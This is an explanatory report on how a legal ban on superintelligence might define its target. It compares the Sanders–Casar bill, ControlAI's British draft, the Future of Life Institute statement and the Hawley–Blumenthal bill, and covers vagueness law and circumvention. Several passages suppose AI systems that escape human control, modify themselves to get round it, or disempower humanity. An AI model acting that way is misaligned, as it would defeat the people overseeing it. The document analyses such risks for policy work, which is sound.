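# Defining superintelligence for a legal ban: technical criteria and general principles

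## What a ban on superintelligence would forbid, and who has proposed one

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, from mathematics and programming to strategy and persuasion. A ban would be a law or treaty that forbids anyone to build it. Proposals for a ban moved from petitions to legislatures in September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the United States Congress and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced one in the British House of Commons. In *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Perrigo (2026) linked both bills to a growing fear that powerful systems will escape human control. Neither bill has become law. Both have to define superintelligence, which is hard because it does not yet exist.

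### Superintelligence and artificial general intelligence

Writers on AI usually distinguish superintelligence from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would perform at about human level across cognitive domains. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes AGI as equalling human reasoning and superintelligence as surpassing AGI. Both terms imply breadth, so a chess program that no grandmaster can beat is not a superintelligence, because it can only play chess. Computers have exceeded people at specialised tasks for decades. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, the hard question for a regulator is when improvement across enough different abilities becomes unacceptable.

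People already disagree about whether today's products count as AGI. On 3 September 2026, the day Sanders announced his bill, OpenAI released its model Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that the model might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The public meaning of "superintelligence" is also unsettled. Later that month, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that he would call AI in general "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" makes it sound fake, Roll Call reported.

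A legislature therefore has to define superintelligence, and the existing proposals define it differently. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a press release from the Future of Life Institute (a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI), defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, a slightly lower bar than "essentially all". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, includes systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would cover AGI as well. In Britain, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the campaign group ControlAI's draft of Sobel's bill, defines it as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can defeat or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and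 the police. This definition makes no comparison with people.

### Forbidding something before it exists

A ban on selling or using a product applies to something that already exists. An inspector can buy a toy, test its paint for lead and order the shop to remove it from sale. A ban on development has to apply earlier, while the company has only chips, code, data, a partly trained model and staff who plan to build a superintelligence. If authorities wait for a finished system they can test, the ban on development will already have failed, and they will only be able to enforce a ban on use.

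Supporters of a ban consider that too late, because they fear a system that people cannot switch off. The US federal agency that Sanders and Casar want to create would still, among its other duties, supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence. It is hard to see how its officials would enforce such an order against a system that, under one part of the sponsors' definition, can plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity.

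Developers learn much of what a large model can do only by testing it during and after training, so a company may not know when it starts a project whether a ban would cover the resulting model.

ControlAI's draft makes it an offence to deploy or operate a superintelligent system, and a prosecutor would have to prove that the system is superintelligent. A separate offence covers engaging in activities "designed to develop" such a system, or acting with reckless disregard to the risk of developing one. A prosecutor could prove this offence with evidence of purpose or risk, even if no system had been finished. The draft also restricts what it calls precursors, meaning things that would come before superintelligence or make it possible: computing power, abilities such as breaking into computer networks, and the automation of AI research.

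A drawback of intervening this early is that developers could face prosecution even if they never meant to build superintelligence. Suppose a security firm trains a model to break into networks on its own, to find its customers' weak points. Under the draft, work designed to produce a material improvement in that skill counts as facilitating the development of superintelligence, so the firm could be prosecuted.

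### "Drive carefully" and the speed limit

Traffic law has a milder form of the same problem, since it is meant to prevent collisions and so must apply before they happen. Most countries both require motorists to drive carefully and set specific speed limits, such as 30 miles an hour.

"Drive carefully" is a *principle*, a general prohibition that a court applies case by case. Lawyers call it a standard. The speed limit is a *threshold*, a measurable line fixed in advance, and lawyers call this kind of provision a rule. The *trigger* is the fact that brings a driver under the prohibition. For the speed limit it is a reading on a speed gun, and for the principle it is careless driving, which somebody has to judge.

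A speed limit uses speed as a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the danger the law is meant to prevent. A limit of 30 is *over-inclusive* because it forbids some harmless driving, such as doing 35 on an empty, straight road at dawn. It is also *under-inclusive* because it allows some dangerous driving, such as doing 29 past a school gate on black ice. Such limits also encourage *circumvention*, which means keeping to the letter of a prohibition while doing what it was meant to prevent. If heavy lorries have a lower limit than vans, a haulier can buy vans just under the qualifying weight and send the same freight down the same road at the old speed.

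The principle applies to the driver on the ice, but it gives motorists little advance notice of what is forbidden, and two courts may disagree about the same bend in the road.

A ban on superintelligence cannot draw on the experience that supports both devices in traffic law. Judges can interpret "carefully" in light of decades of careless driving, and road authorities could use collision counts to choose a limit of 30 rather than 50. Superintelligence has no comparable body of cases or accident record. One bad driver also does limited damage, and the law can improve after each crash, whereas those who want a ban believe that a single violation might do irreparable damage. They will therefore accept a good deal of over-inclusion. Others see more to lose from it. *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, in The Standard, gives the critics' view that slower development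 in the United States would weaken the country's competitiveness. Much of the disagreement over wording is about how likely and how large the danger is, which better drafting will not settle.

### The proposals and their status in December 2026

The oldest of the current proposals is the Future of Life Institute's statement, launched on 22 October 2025, although its press release is now dated 27 March 2026. The one-sentence statement calls for a prohibition that would last until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. A requirement that must be met before a prohibition ends is called a *lifting condition*. Hardin's list of the first signatories includes the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. The statement has no legal force and does not name a body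 that would apply it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California organisation that has long warned of the dangers of superintelligence, has drafted an international agreement. States that joined would, among other things, limit the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI model. The draft binds nobody unless governments adopt it.

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the bill on 23 September. It would permanently forbid superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence is staffed and has safety rules in place. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. The Standard gives the bill numbers as S. 5493 in the Senate and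 H.R. 10538 in the House, where Casar introduced his version a day after Sanders. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reports that some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, but describes it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but told Roll Call that he preferred "a more measured approach".

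Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections of November 2026, which changed the bill's odds of passing. On 2 December Sanders declared AI a national emergency in a Senate speech, but this had no legal effect because only the president can make such a declaration. No vote followed, and the Senate bill had not moved since it went to the Commerce Committee in September, according to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026). Bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors have to reintroduce theirs in the new Congress in January 2027, and may change its definitions when they do. Sanders plans to reintroduce it, according to *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency on Senate floor* (Curi, 2026).

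A Democratic majority can give the new bill hearings and a vote. Sanders is due to chair the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions, but his bill went to a different committee. If both chambers pass the bill, Trump, who has resisted calls for closer oversight of AI, could veto it. Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him.

Sobel introduced the British bill on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, a procedure that gives backbenchers up to ten minutes to argue for a bill of their own. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. The government refused (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*), but it left open the possibility of narrower measures on national security, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK govt won't back ban on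 superintelligent AI*. Bills from individual members very rarely become law in Britain because Parliament gives them little time, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

The Commons had set 13 November for the second reading, when MPs first debate a bill's general purpose. Five days after that date, Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, announced a debate led by another MP and called it the first of its kind, which suggests that the House had not reached Sobel's bill. Burnham has since moved some way towards the campaigners' concerns. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he calls for international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI systems, and proposes a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. But none of the four guardrails he wants other governments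 to accept would prohibit superintelligence.

### Six ways of stating the ban

The proposals use six definitions of what is forbidden. The definitions differ in what triggers the ban, and so in what an inspector would have to look for.

| How the ban is stated | What triggers it | An example |
|---|---|---|
| A general principle | A judgment that a project amounts to developing superintelligence | The Future of Life Institute's statement |
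| A comparison with human ability | The system's performance beside that of people | The first part of the definition by Sanders and Casar |
| A description of the danger | The system's power to overcome a government or disempower humanity | ControlAI's definition |
| A capability test | A result on a test of some named ability, such as cyberattack | Test thresholds that ministers could set under ControlAI's draft |
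| A limit on training compute | The number of arithmetic operations that went into training the model | MIRI's draft agreement |
| A ban on research by its aim or method | The purpose of the work, or the technique | The ban on automating AI research in ControlAI's draft |

Drafters seldom rely on one of these alone, and they attach different consequences to each. In the House version of the American bill, a training run of 10²⁵ operations brings a model under the temporary pause, according to The Standard, while the permanent ban depends on what the system can do. Under ControlAI's draft, large suppliers of computing power would have to keep a register of their customers and report to the government, or face a civil penalty. A researcher who intentionally set out to automate AI research could go to prison for life, even if the work produced nothing resembling a superintelligence.

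## A ban stated as a general principle

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls in one sentence for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would stay in place at least until scientists broadly agreed that the development "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported it. More than 71,000 people had signed the statement by July 2026.

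### What the sentence forbids

Because the ban is on development, a company would break it by building a superintelligence, even if it never released the system. The opening of Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) makes this less clear by describing a ban that would last until the technology "can be deployed safely".

The sentence does not define superintelligence. The closest thing to a definition is in a short preamble headed "Context", which says that many AI companies have the stated goal of building a superintelligence that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A lawyer would have to argue that this description of the companies' goal also defines the word in the sentence that follows the preamble. The signatories also welcome "innovative AI tools" in the preamble, so they presumably do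 not want to stop ordinary AI.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who signed the statement, offers a working interpretation of it in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He thinks society should not let anyone take an action that has a substantial chance of being the proximate cause of superintelligence, meaning a cause close enough to the result to be responsible for it. He adds that the statement's loudest critics do not expect superintelligence within the next few years. If they are right, a reasonable ban would hardly affect AI development in that time.

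Other signatories describe the sentence differently. In Hardin's press release, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says that it only proposes requiring adequate safety measures and is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore says in the same release that superintelligent machines are dangerous, immoral and completely unnecessary, which sounds like a reason never to build them.

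The signatories' motives differ too. In November 2025, the podcaster Liron Shapira hosted a debate about the statement, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, defended the statement against Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Tegmark said that Mike Mullen, a retired admiral, signed because he saw loss of control as a threat to national security, that Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders feared workers would become obsolete and depend on handouts, and that religious leaders were concerned about human dignity.

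A judge applying a ban stated only as a principle would ask what the ban was for, and the signers' motives lead to different answers. Suppose a company builds a system that can do every office job but always obeys an order to shut down. That system might be legal given Mullen's reason for signing, but it would be illegal given Bannon's.

### When the ban would end

The prohibition is "not lifted before" both conditions hold, so both are minimum requirements for lifting it. The sentence does not require a government to end the ban once scientists and the public agree.

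To judge whether there is a scientific consensus, somebody would have to decide which scientists count and how broad their agreement must be. Researchers at AI companies know the systems best but have money at stake, and a panel that excluded them would lose much of the expertise. Tegmark put the chance of losing control of superintelligence at over 90% if AI stays unregulated. Ball put the chance of AI taking over and killing large numbers of people at about 0.01%. They were answering slightly different questions, but a gap that wide between two informed people suggests that a consensus is a long way off.

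Another difficulty is that "will be done safely" is a prediction about how people will behave. Scientists might agree that a safe method exists but still doubt that every company would use it.

Measured public buy-in depends heavily on how poll answers are counted. Hardin reports that in the institute's own poll, 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the present lack of regulation. Tegmark concludes from the 5% that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence, but that figure includes everyone who did not choose the status quo, whatever they wanted instead. An official who had to certify public opinion could defend either 64% or 95%. The ban's wording also does not specify which country's public must agree, although a superintelligence built in California would affect people in Nairobi.

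It also does not specify who would certify that the conditions are met. A national academy of sciences could report on whether the first is met, and a referendum could settle the second. If the legislature certified public support by voting, the second condition would add little, because a legislature can already repeal its own laws. For the same reason, an ordinary Act of Congress could not bind a later Congress to either condition. Both would mainly be political promises unless a treaty or a constitutional amendment contained them.

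Ball argues that the first condition is self-defeating. He told Tegmark that scientists cannot find out whether a superintelligence is safe by speculation, and have to build at least large parts of one and test it under constraint. A ban on development would stop the research that could end the ban, unless the government licensed a favoured group to continue. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Ball says that the safety clause troubled him, and that he would have stayed silent if the signatories had simply said "never". This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, because he thought the clause was a concession to people like Ball.

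Another participant in that exchange, Simeon, replied that developers can prove safety before they build. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could prove a superintelligence safe, and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level. But the sentence does not define an acceptable level, so two scientists who agreed on the size of the risk could still disagree about whether the condition was met. Sanders and Casar avoid this problem by making their ban permanent.

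### The case for stopping at a principle

Tegmark told Ball that the vagueness was deliberate. He argued that people agreed they wanted to ban child pornography before experts worked out how to define "child" and "pornography", and that this agreement created the political will to draft the law. He has made the same argument about child labour. Campaigners against it did not need to settle on minimum ages before they started. In the United States, the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 eventually set a general minimum age of 16, with exceptions, and 18 for hazardous work.

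According to Mowshowitz, the blogger Scott Alexander defended the statement on similar grounds. Alexander argued that a vague declaration creates common knowledge, in which people know that others share their view and that those others know it too, and that specific plans can follow. Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement than a ban on superintelligence. Mowshowitz accepted that but was not convinced it mattered, because he thought the same principles applied.

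A U.S. Senate draft of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), dated the day before the bill's introduction in March 2026, quotes the sentence in its findings, where a bill gives its reasons. The section that would stop construction begins by defining an AI data centre. The drafters therefore used the principle to justify a ban on building data centres, which inspectors can locate.

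A principle can also remain usable as technology advances. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Developers have since passed that level many times. A permanent law with that trigger would by now cover many ordinary products, whereas the 2025 sentence still refers to something nobody has built.

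Ball thinks the word "superintelligence" also becomes less useful over time. He borrowed a comparison that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has used about AGI, in which a driver far from Chicago can simply head for the city but needs a street and a house number once he gets close. "Superintelligence" was a useful label in 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book with that title, but Ball expects lawmakers to need narrower terms as the systems improve. A principle can therefore stay valid for decades while giving developers less and less help in deciding what to do next.

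### Prior approval without a definition

Supporters of a principle also want to shift the burden of proof. An ordinary prohibition requires prosecutors to show that a company did something forbidden, whereas a system of prior approval requires the company to show that its product is safe before it may proceed. When Shapira raised the difficulty of defining superintelligence in law, Tegmark replied that the law did not need to define it.

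He proposed an AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States. Developers of a system that "plausible experts" think could cause harm would have to convince independent specialists that it would not, for example, teach terrorists to make biological weapons or overthrow the government. If they failed, the agency would turn them down, and they could try again later. The law would not have to use the word "superintelligence".

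Tegmark's main illustration was thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects when pregnant women took it for nausea. He said a special rule against medicines that cause missing limbs would have been foolish because the next drug might damage the kidneys instead. Thalidomide harmed roughly 10,000 children worldwide, not more than 100,000 American babies as he claimed, and very few of them were American because the FDA never approved it. Starting in 1960, more than a year before doctors publicly linked the drug to birth defects, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey held up the manufacturer's application because she found the evidence of safety too weak. This history supports Tegmark's argument better than his version does, because Kelsey kept a harmful product off the US market without a legal definition of the harm.

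Ball objected that regulators seldom ask anyone to prove a negative. The Federal Aviation Administration requires evidence about an aircraft's parts, such as whether a turbine blade has the right chemistry, rather than proof that the aircraft will never crash. He could not see what the equivalent evidence would be for a system that can do almost anything. Tegmark answered that companies could estimate a rate of failure, as nuclear engineers do when they calculate that a meltdown should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation. In the United States, that figure is a policy goal of the nuclear regulator. Engineers can estimate the meltdown rate because they know how pumps and valves fail, but nobody has comparable data on how an AI system more capable than its makers would fail.

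Prior approval also requires one definition, because the law must specify who has to apply. The FDA can require approval for drugs because a statute defines "drug." "A system that plausible experts think could cause harm" might describe a chatbot, a trading program or a tool for designing proteins. Still, a mistake in this definition does less damage than one in a criminal ban, because a company wrongly required to apply loses time and money instead of having its engineers sent to prison.

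If the danger of superintelligence begins during training, approval would also have to come earlier than it does for drugs. The FDA controls the testing of new drugs on people and then their sale, but chemists can make a new compound without its approval. AI developers would need permission before they start training. Nuclear power is the closer model, since an American company needs a permit before it builds a reactor.

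### Open-ended power for officials

Ball objected more broadly that a ban has to be a law, and a law has to define what it bans. He imagined a future model, GPT-7, that had solved the open problems of mathematics and was better than anyone at coding and legal reasoning. He expected something like it by about 2030 and did not consider it inherently dangerous, but he thought a ban would cover it under most definitions of superintelligence.

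Ball expected a regulator's remit to grow if the law left the definition to it. He thought an agency that began by asking whether a model might seize power would soon hear from industries and trade unions that feared competition from the model, and might then also require that it destroy no jobs. He also expected a research monopoly, possibly a worldwide cartel of governments, because only an officially approved group could study the forbidden systems. Mowshowitz records that Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, endorsed Ball's criticism and called the text a "Stop AI" letter.

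Mowshowitz rejected the idea that the only choices are building superintelligence as soon as possible and creating a global authority with unchecked power. Simeon pointed out that countries already ban technologies they consider unsafe without centralising power in that way. In the debate, Tegmark agreed that a regulator's mission could expand as Ball feared. He would be happy to start with a single light requirement that companies make a good quantitative case, before launch, that their systems will not overthrow the US government.

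Earlier in the debate, Ball had conceded more than his opening statement suggested. He would not support a law that made nine people, such as the justices of the Supreme Court, vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world. But he would not worry much about the results, because he expected them to vote 9–0 to release GPT-7. He feared a panel that also had to consider jobs and the economy. A legislature could meet much of this objection by giving the agency one narrow question to decide and no other powers. The ban would then do less for signatories such as Bannon and Sanders, who were concerned about jobs.

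### Prison terms and the vagueness doctrine

In the United States, a vague ban could also fail in court. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government from taking away anyone's liberty without due process of law, and the Supreme Court has long held that an excessively vague criminal statute violates this guarantee. Such a statute can be void for vagueness because ordinary people cannot tell what conduct it punishes (lack of *fair notice*), or because it gives police, prosecutors and judges so little guidance that they can punish whomever they choose (*arbitrary enforcement*).

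*Johnson v. United States* (2015) is a leading modern case. Samuel Johnson pleaded guilty to possessing a firearm after a felony conviction, which then carried at most 10 years in prison. Under the Armed Career Criminal Act, three earlier convictions for a "violent felony" raised the sentence to at least 15 years. The Act named burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives, and added a catch-all for any crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury". The trial judge counted Johnson's earlier conviction for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun as a violent felony and sentenced him to 15 years.

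The Supreme Court struck down the catch-all. In the majority opinion, Justice Antonin Scalia identified two uncertainties that together made it unworkable. Under the Court's earlier rulings, judges had to ignore what the defendant had done, imagine the "ordinary case" of his crime, and estimate how dangerous that was. They also had to decide how much risk was enough, with little guidance from the Act. The Court had tried to explain the catch-all in four earlier cases, but lower courts still disagreed about it. Scalia also rejected the argument that a vague law is valid as long as some conduct plainly falls within it.

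If Congress enacted the institute's sentence as it stands and attached a prison term, a jury would have to imagine what an unfinished model might have become, much as judges had to imagine an ordinary crime. It would then have to decide how far above human ability is "significantly" and how many tasks are "essentially all". The government could not save the law by pointing out that some machines would obviously qualify.

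A superintelligence case would differ from *Johnson* in ways that help the ban. Scalia wrote that courts can generally apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did, and a jury in a superintelligence case would have emails, training plans and test results to examine. The Court has also upheld broad criminal laws. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), it accepted criminal penalties under the Sherman Act, which forbids restraint of trade in very general words. But the judges who interpreted that Act could draw on a long history of trade disputes, whereas there have been no cases about superintelligence.

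Requiring guilty knowledge also makes vagueness less of a problem. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the prison terms in the Sanders–Casar bill would apply to certain people who violate it "recklessly". In criminal law, recklessness usually means that the defendant knew of a serious risk and ignored it. This requirement would protect an engineer who did not know her project might produce a superintelligence. It would help her less if she knew exactly what the model could do but could not tell whether the law counted that as superintelligence.

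The Sanders bill contains a definition, but accounts of it vary. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the definition covers systems that outperform humans in most domains or tasks. According to the sponsors' summary, it also covers systems that only match humans. This difference could determine whether a company building AGI is committing a crime.

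Requiring prior approval would make violations easier to prove, because prosecutors could use records to show that a developer trained a model without the required licence. The US Supreme Court is more tolerant of vague business regulation when the penalties are civil, partly because a company can ask the regulator what a rule means before it acts. A British court could not strike down an Act of Parliament for vagueness, but it could declare the Act incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires criminal law to be foreseeable.

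### How developers could get round a vague ban

A vague ban is harder to evade than a numerical threshold in one respect, since companies can't stop just short of an undefined limit. But its vagueness also makes it harder to enforce. The Sanders and Casar summary promises penalties for attempts to circumvent the prohibition, though a prosecutor can't prove circumvention without knowing what the prohibition covers.

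The easiest way to evade such a ban is to change the label. Tegmark complained that companies already stretch the word "superintelligence", and that Mark Zuckerberg had talked about it almost as if it had something to do with Meta's glasses. If the law banned anything called superintelligence, the same companies could call their next model a research assistant.

A court would look past the name, but relabelling can still work when the law depends on a product's declared purpose. Ball mentioned a genetically engineered bacterium that Lumina sells to prevent tooth decay, and said it needed no FDA approval because the law treats it as a probiotic. However, American law has no separate category for probiotics, and whether a product counts as a drug depends largely on what its seller claims it is for. Similarly, federal law bans chemicals closely related to illegal drugs if the seller intends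 people to consume them, so dealers sold stimulants as "bath salts" labelled "not for human consumption". Prosecutors can defeat such a label if they find other evidence of intent, such as internal messages in the case of an AI company.

A company could also exploit the difficulty of drawing a line between similar models by making each one only slightly better than the last one approved. Ball predicted that regulators would permit GPT-6 and then decide that GPT-7 was too frightening, with no clear reason for drawing the line there. Mowshowitz's test, a "substantial chance" of causing superintelligence, has a similar weakness when the risk is spread across many projects. If a company ran 20 independent projects, each with a 2% chance of producing a superintelligence, a regulator might not call any single project's chance substantial, but the chance that at least one would succeed is about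 33% (1 − 0.98²⁰).

Competition regulators have faced this tactic. American law forbids a merger that may "substantially" lessen competition, but a firm can buy many small rivals without any single purchase seeming to do so. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission sued U.S. Anesthesia Partners, alleging that it had come to dominate anaesthesia in parts of Texas by buying more than a dozen practices over about a decade. Federal merger guidelines issued that year let officials examine a series of purchases together. An AI regulator could likewise judge a company's research programme as a whole, if the law required the company to disclose all of it.

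Finally, a company can influence the officials who interpret the principle. An agency that enforces a vague ban has to publish guidance on what counts, and developers will then follow that guidance instead of the statute. Ball noted that such "soft law" already steers other regulated industries towards some technologies and away from others. AI companies have argued over legal categories before. In 2022, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, OpenAI told European officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, according to documents that *Time* published the following year.

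Research on dangerous viruses provides a closer example. In 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments that it could "reasonably" expect to make certain viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. Two years later the National Institutes of Health asked whether the pause covered coronavirus experiments planned by EcoHealth Alliance, a research organisation it funded. EcoHealth argued that it did not, and the agency agreed, on condition that the researchers stop if a modified virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. Emails reported by *The Intercept* in 2021 showed that EcoHealth's president had proposed that limit.

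## Wording that compares AI with human ability

Legislators who want something firmer than a general principle have defined a system as superintelligent when it does better than humans at enough things. Everyone has a rough idea of what humans can do, so this wording is easy to understand and to defend in a speech. It is much harder to apply, because people's abilities vary enormously and an AI system can be far better than people at one task and very bad at another.

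### The definitions side by side

A year before the Sanders–Casar bill, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a definition in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which they introduced on 29 September 2025. Their definition covers AI that has, or "can easily be modified" to have, all three of the following characteristics. The AI can work "autonomously and effectively for long stretches of time" in open-ended environments and towards broad objectives. It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks", including decision-making, learning and adaptive behaviour. It also has the potential to change or improve its own functions independently, in ways that could plausibly get round human control.

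The bill would not ban a system that met this definition. It would require developers of the largest models to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, and fine those that refused at least $1 million a day. The programme's staff would help Congress judge whether AI might become superintelligent and propose ways to prevent or manage that, possibly including nationalisation. A badly drafted definition would therefore make a report to Congress less useful, without exposing anyone to prison.

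The summary that Sanders and Casar published on 3 September 2026 uses much of the same wording to support a permanent ban. Their first test keeps the phrases "can easily be modified" and "match or exceed", and applies them "across a broad range of domains or tasks", but leaves out long autonomous operation and self-modification. They added a second test, the capability to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A system that met either test would be illegal.

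The table sets these definitions beside ControlAI's draft of the British bill, which makes no comparison with people.

| Text | What makes AI superintelligent | Parts a system must meet | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | Long autonomous operation; performance that can "match or exceed" that of humans in "most domains or tasks"; potential to modify itself and escape control | All three | Officials study the risk and advise Congress |
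| Sanders–Casar summary, 3 September 2026 | Capabilities that "match or exceed" those of humans in "a broad range" of domains or tasks; or the capability to disempower humanity | Either | Permanent ban |
| Sanders–Casar press release, 23 September 2026 | AI that "exceeds" humans in "most domains"; or the capability to destroy or disempower humanity | Either | Permanent ban |
| ControlAI's draft | The ability to damage national security by defeating or getting round the armed forces, government, intelligence services and police | The single test | Ban |

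### From "match or exceed" to "exceeds"

Accounts of the Sanders–Casar definition conflict mainly because the sponsors changed their wording during September. Their wording was inconsistent even on the first day. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, which the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders published with the summary, described systems that "surpass human intelligence".

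When the sponsors unveiled the bill on 23 September, "match" was no longer in the definition in their press release. The Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints the release, and Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes the same definition, an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". Reports that repeat a press release add little evidence, but the Associated Press and Stan both had the bill itself. The Associated Press, which received it before other outlets, also wrote "exceeds" in a story carried by the Los Angeles Times. Stan, who linked to the text, described a system that beats people in most domains or tasks. The sponsors therefore almost certainly removed "match" and replaced "a broad range" with "most" before they introduced the bill. Their release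 also omits "can easily be modified", though a one-sentence description might leave that out for brevity.

Both changes narrow the ban, since a law that kept "match" would also forbid AGI, the thing OpenAI set out to build.

Removing the word may not exempt AGI from the ban. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such a system already exceeds people at most paid work, and a court could easily decide that it exceeds them across most domains too. A system that is at least as good as people at everything is unlikely to be exactly as good at everything, so it will probably be better at most things.

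The two words are also hard to tell apart in a test. Suppose people answer 80% of 200 questions correctly and a model answers 82%. The standard error on the model's score, which measures how much the score would vary by chance across similar sets of questions, is about 2.7 percentage points. The two-point lead could easily be luck, so nobody could say which side of the line the developer was on.

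### "All" against "either"

Adding a criterion narrows a definition that requires a system to meet all the criteria, but broadens one that requires it to meet any one of them. An AI office assistant that equals people at most desk work but acts only when instructed falls outside the Hawley–Blumenthal definition because it lacks autonomy, but inside the Sanders–Casar summary of 3 September. A specialised cyberweapon that could bring down a government but not write a school essay would also fall outside the first and inside the second.

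It is also harder to prove that a system meets an "all" definition. If an official is 80% sure that a system meets each of three requirements, and her doubts are unrelated, she can be only about 51% sure that it meets all three (0.8³). If she is 80% sure that it meets each of two alternative tests, she can be 96% sure that it meets at least one.

They also give a developer more ways to avoid the definition. A company could build a system that outperformed every living scientist but make it stop each hour for instructions, so that it never operated alone for long. This would do little harm under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, because the duty to take part in testing does not depend on the definition. If Congress copied the definition into a ban, however, the company could use the hourly stops to avoid the ban.

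Sanders and Casar use the third Hawley–Blumenthal characteristic differently. According to Roll Call, their bill lists a system's ability to modify its own functions as one of several "superintelligence precursor characteristics." Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) counts six, and reports that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed even one. A trait that Hawley and Blumenthal treated as one of three parts of superintelligence would therefore be enough by itself for a ban. Ordinary software, such as a shopping site's recommendation engine that retrains nightly on new sales, might then need an exemption.

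In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, reinterprets the letters of AGI as autonomy, generality and intelligence. He treats high levels of all three together as the dangerous combination, and would regulate a system more strictly the more of the three it has. A program that predicts protein shapes is highly capable at one task. A self-driving car is also autonomous, but it can only drive. A chatbot that answers expert questions on any subject and then waits for the next question has generality and intelligence without much autonomy.

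Aguirre wants companies to avoid the full combination and build tools that people direct, so a developer that removed autonomy from its model to escape the strictest rules would be doing what he hopes for. But his scheme is vulnerable if someone else can restore the autonomy. Within three weeks of GPT-4's release in March 2023, a programmer published Auto-GPT, free software that had the model set its own tasks and work through them in a loop. It often got stuck, but adding the loop had taken very little work.

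### "Can easily be modified"

This phrase is meant to stop a developer from selling a system that falls just short of the legal threshold. Neither Hawley and Blumenthal nor Sanders and Casar explain what counts as easy or who must find it easy.

Developers and users can improve a model a great deal without retraining it from scratch. Davidson, Denain, Villalobos and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques such as teaching a model to use a web browser, prompting it to reason in steps, and choosing the best of many answers. They estimated how much extra training compute would have produced each improvement. On the particular tests where researchers had tried them, most of the techniques were equivalent to increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some to increasing it more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning,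 a short round of additional training, typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

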